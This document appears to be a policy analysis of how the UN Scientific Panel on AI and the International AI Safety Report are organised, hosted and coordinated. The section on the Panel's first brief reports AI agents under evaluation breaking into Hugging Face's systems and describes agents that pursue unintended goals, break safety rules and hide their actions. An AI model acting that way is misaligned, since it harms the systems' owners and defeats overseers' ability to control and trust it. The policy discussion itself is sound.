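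The preliminary report is a global assessment, as she expected. Its executive summary describes risks in words without scoring them, so a reader in 2027 will have trouble measuring change against it. National self-assessment could also address part of the paper's concern about political support, because governments would contribute their own evidence without gaining control over the text. But many governments are not equipped to do this. The Panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

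### The first brief, and what remains untested

On 21 September 2026 the Panel released its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Researchers had long named three conditions for it: a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's two co-chairs, said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

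The brief's immediate lesson is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The Panel is more worried about training, because current methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable. It recommends adapting practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but doubts that these will be enough for more capable agents.

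The UN describes the Panel as an "early-warning system", whereas Pouget and colleagues planned scheduled reports that would bring research together, not warnings about specific incidents. The Hugging Face brief falls between a warning and a scheduled report. It appeared too late to warn anyone about the breach, but it gave governments an analysis within months and linked the case to wider research. An IPCC-style approval process could not have produced it in that time. Working this quickly also carries a risk, since the Panel published an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

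So far this record is evidence against one of the paper's predictions. Pouget and colleagues feared that a UN process run by scientists could dilute the content on AI's risks, but the first such process has produced two blunt warnings about loss of control in three months. Two publications are a small sample, and their tone may be due as much to the Panel's members, who include Bengio, as to its rules. A later panel with different members could be more timid under the same resolution.

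Their other fear, that governments would not feel bound by a report they had no part in writing, has not really been tested. A government can agree with a warning at a launch event without committing itself to anything. The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the second governmental dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The co-chairs of that dialogue must then seek "common understandings" among governments on the priorities for international AI governance, and the General Assembly will review the compact that led to the Panel. Governments will then have to decide how much of the Panel's account they accept, and they may argue over its findings at that stage instead of during the drafting.

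## Who should run the yearly report on advanced AI, and how it should relate to the UN's

Pouget and colleagues would give independent academics editorial control of the report on advanced AI, which would come out at least once a year. Governments could at most endorse the questions the report would cover.

Even if governments only choose the questions, they have some power, since a government that fears the answer to a question can try to keep it off the list. But agreeing on a list of questions should take far less time than agreeing on a summary line by line, and the scientists would still decide how to answer.

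The British-led interim report already worked much like this, but Britain had committed to only one more edition. Its successor would need a permanent host that could provide a secretariat and funding.

### Three possible hosts

Pouget and colleagues compare possible hosts on four criteria. A competent host has the knowledge of AI and the administrative skill to manage the work well. An independent host can protect the scientists from political and commercial pressure. A robust host has money and political support that will last. A globally inclusive host can involve countries from every region, including rivals in AI.

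One candidate is the network of AI safety institutes (AISIs), the government bodies that test and study advanced AI. The others are the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation whose members include national academies and international scientific unions.

| | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI network | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
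| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

These ratings are the authors' judgements of how the candidates compare, and other experts could reasonably have rated them differently.

Nobody could know in August 2024 how well the AISI network would work, because it barely existed. At the Seoul summit in May, governments had announced that they intended to cooperate, but they launched the network only in November. The British institute had supported the interim report, which counted in the network's favour. The institutes also had the backing of rich governments, although this made them less independent. The network had a clear problem with inclusiveness, because China was not a founding member. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission,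 France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It would be hard to present a report on advanced AI as global if one of the two leading AI powers had no part in it.

The OECD has long experience running expert reports and has worked on AI policy for years, but its member governments fund it, and China is not a member. No government controls the International Science Council, and its members include both Chinese and Western scientific organisations, but it had no comparable record on AI and no large budget of its own.

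The Council rates higher than the OECD on independence and inclusiveness, and lower only on competence. The Council's weakness is easier to fix, because a host with enough money can hire AI specialists, while the OECD can't easily change its membership. The difficulty is getting the money, which would most likely come from governments.

The UN would include more countries than any of the three, but Pouget and colleagues advise against having it run the report because it has limited technical knowledge and its scientists could face political pressure.

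### A conference as a source of consensus

In a later paper, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University separates three jobs: producing evidence, summarising it, and forming a consensus about what it means. He considers Bengio's report the best summary available and thinks it should stay a summary, since it already takes more than a hundred people many months to produce. He finds that nobody is forming a consensus, and wants NeurIPS, the machine-learning research conference, to do this.

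Bommasani suggests three inexpensive trials. A standing working group could meet through the year and present its conclusions at NeurIPS. The conference could open a track for papers that survey researchers' views or examine why studies conflict. It could also stage debates on disputed questions and poll researchers before and after. He would begin with technical questions that laws already depend on, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good basis for deciding which models to regulate.

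Bommasani expects two objections. Some researchers will say that the conference shouldn't deal with policy, and he replies that it already accepts papers on the subject. Others will say that the field is too divided. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed sharply at first, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on how to measure them.

On the four criteria, NeurIPS is strong in scientific competence and open to researchers everywhere, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. It has little experience of writing for governments. Its independence is also questionable because, as Bommasani acknowledges, it depends heavily on money from the AI industry. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, but such rules work best on individuals, and NeurIPS would still need the industry's money. His proposal would add something useful to a yearly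 report, but the report would still need an institution to host it.

Bommasani also thinks that duplicate work does little harm when people are gathering evidence, but that separate efforts to form a consensus can divide a field. By that reasoning, the two reports can safely coexist as summaries of the research, but would cause trouble if each issued its own official verdict.

### What happened to the safety institutes

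Events have tested the network's "strong" rating for robustness more than any other rating. The British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a change that BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links to a sharper focus on national security. That June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Department of Commerce intended it to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research.

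In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name too, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed commitment to the science of testing AI. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members as at the launch, including the United States, so no member had left and China had not joined. The members have since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice in evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

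CAISI, the American member, has had a difficult 2026. It kept testing models and expanded its work with companies, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that one director, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking over, according to MeriTalk. Between the two departures, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo, which cites a Wall Street Journal article with unnamed sources. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about the matter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

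The rating held if it required only that the organisations survive, since they did and still test advanced AI. But their purpose changed, and the American organisation's freedom to publish changed too, which matters more to a yearly public report than whether an office survives. Pouget and colleagues treated robustness and independence as separate criteria, but the two are closely connected for a government body because the ministers who provide reliable funding can also redirect the work.

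Britain has a better record. It has supported the report under both the Conservative government that commissioned it and its Labour successor. A network hosting the report would probably have continued with British support as its American member became less and less reliable, which is close to what has happened to the report itself.

### Coordination without dependence

The two reports could duplicate or undermine each other, so Pouget and colleagues' third recommendation is that the organisers coordinate. They could sign formal agreements about their roles, give each other observer status at meetings, hold joint events and share some experts. A UN working group on advanced AI could then use the latest yearly report without repeating the research.

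The organisers should not make either report depend on the other. If the yearly report had to wait for a UN publication date, it would lose the speed that justified a separate report. If its findings had to match the UN's, governments negotiating the UN text would gain influence over scientists who were supposed to be independent of them. Countries with no role in the yearly report might also object if its conclusions had to appear in a UN document issued in their name.

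Pouget and colleagues cite the Stern Review to show that a report can matter without formal ties. The British government commissioned Nicholas Stern to study the economics of climate change and published his review in 2006. Stern estimated that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of global output each year, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%. His review had no official place in the IPCC's work, but it changed how finance ministries discussed climate change.

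The Stern Review is a good example of influence but a weaker guide to how a yearly report should work. Stern wrote a single study that made an argument and recommended policies, whereas the AI report has to summarise disputed research every year without recommending anything. Other economists also attacked his figures, particularly the high value he placed on harm to future generations. Governments could use the review, and the IPCC could publish its next assessment, without anyone having to settle that dispute, which is an advantage of keeping the review separate from the IPCC.

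### The report since 2025

Bengio's report continued beyond its original mandate. The UK government published the first full edition, with 96 expert contributors, on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. In October 2025 the team issued a "key update" on advances in reasoning models and the difficulty of monitoring them, because the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. In a second update that November, Bengio (2025) and 68 co-authors covered technical safeguards and risk management. Pouget and colleagues had asked for a report at least once a year, and the team found that it needed to publish more often.

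Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition on 3 February 2026, ahead of the summit in India. They narrowed its focus to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio explains in his foreword that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other efforts, including the UN Panel.

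This is roughly the division of labour that Pouget and colleagues wanted, and the organisers reached it by adjusting the report's subject. The two assessments still overlap. The 2026 edition has sections on jobs and human autonomy, which the UN Panel also covers. The Panel devoted its first brief to AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, and loss of control is also a central subject of Bengio's report. The press readily treats such a warning as the UN's own, as in IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). Some overlap does no harm, and two groups of experts may catch each other's mistakes, but governments now receive two independent scientific accounts of the same risk.

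The report's editorial rules are also close to what Pouget and colleagues recommended. The writers jointly had full discretion over the content, and the government nominees gave only technical feedback. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI could also comment, and the writers used their comments where they saw fit. Bengio had kept industry representatives out in 2024, so this change brought in more knowledge but made the report look somewhat less independent.

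The report still has no obvious permanent host. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes the report as a British government commission with a secretariat in the AI Security Institute. The 2026 edition names nine secretariat staff from that institute and five from Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated. The OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute contributed research on scenarios for AI's development up to 2030. The OECD, one candidate host, therefore supplies evidence, and the AI Security Institute, which belongs to the network that is another candidate, runs the secretariat. But neither the OECD nor the network as a whole has taken responsibility for the report. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a public announcement of a permanent host or a third edition.

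Support from governments is wide, with one large gap. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of the advisory panel. The countries included China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. A secretariat run by a single Western government involved China simply by inviting it to nominate an expert, so a host's own membership matters less than the table of host ratings suggests.

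The United States is missing from the list, although it took part in the 2025 edition. Bengio said American officials commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. He did not establish whether they objected to the content or were avoiding international commitments in general. The US government had shown little enthusiasm for such work before. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and Axios (2025) found that the Americans at later safety meetings did not always include government officials.

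It is unclear whether any host would have kept the United States involved. It belongs to both the OECD and the AISI network, yet it did not support the report. China is building up its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings. A Chinese-led organisation could one day offer its own assessments, which would make the case for a host that both countries accept stronger than it was in 2024.

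The 2026 edition's account of its mandate and process mentions a UN nominee on the advisory panel and a wish to complement the work of the UN, but no agreement with it. The nominee's seat resembles the observer status that Pouget and colleagues suggested.

### One chair for two bodies

Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing experts, among other mechanisms, and a shared chair is an efficient way to do it. Bengio knows what each group is planning, so he can steer them away from needless repetition and spot contradictions early. This makes it less likely that opponents of regulation will cite one report against the other.

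A shared chair also makes the two reports less independent. The UN Panel warned that policymakers need evidence but may be too late to act by the time it is clear. Bengio and his co-writers had built the 2026 safety report around the same problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Many researchers hold this reasonable view, so the similarity doesn't prove that Bengio brought it to the Panel. But a minister who finds the same warning in both reports should not count it as two fully separate opinions. Critics who distrust Bengio will also have a reason to dismiss both.

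Bengio's public advocacy adds to the problem. Both of his reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. But on 23 September 2026, two days after the UN Panel published its brief on loss of control, he told the UN Security Council that uncontrolled frontier AI was an unprecedented threat and urged governments to act at once (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He does try to keep his roles separate. He was speaking as a researcher and not as chair when he told Transformer that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement, though few people who read a headline will notice the distinction.

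There are checks on his influence. Ressa shares the leadership of the UN Panel, which has 38 other members, and the safety report has two lead writers and a team of more than 30. His role in both also doesn't make either body legally or financially dependent on the other, the kind of tie Pouget and colleagues warned against most clearly. Still, the arrangement lasts only as long as he holds both posts. If the two bodies had different chairs, a written agreement and a few shared writers could provide much of the same connection, and agreement between the reports would be more convincing.
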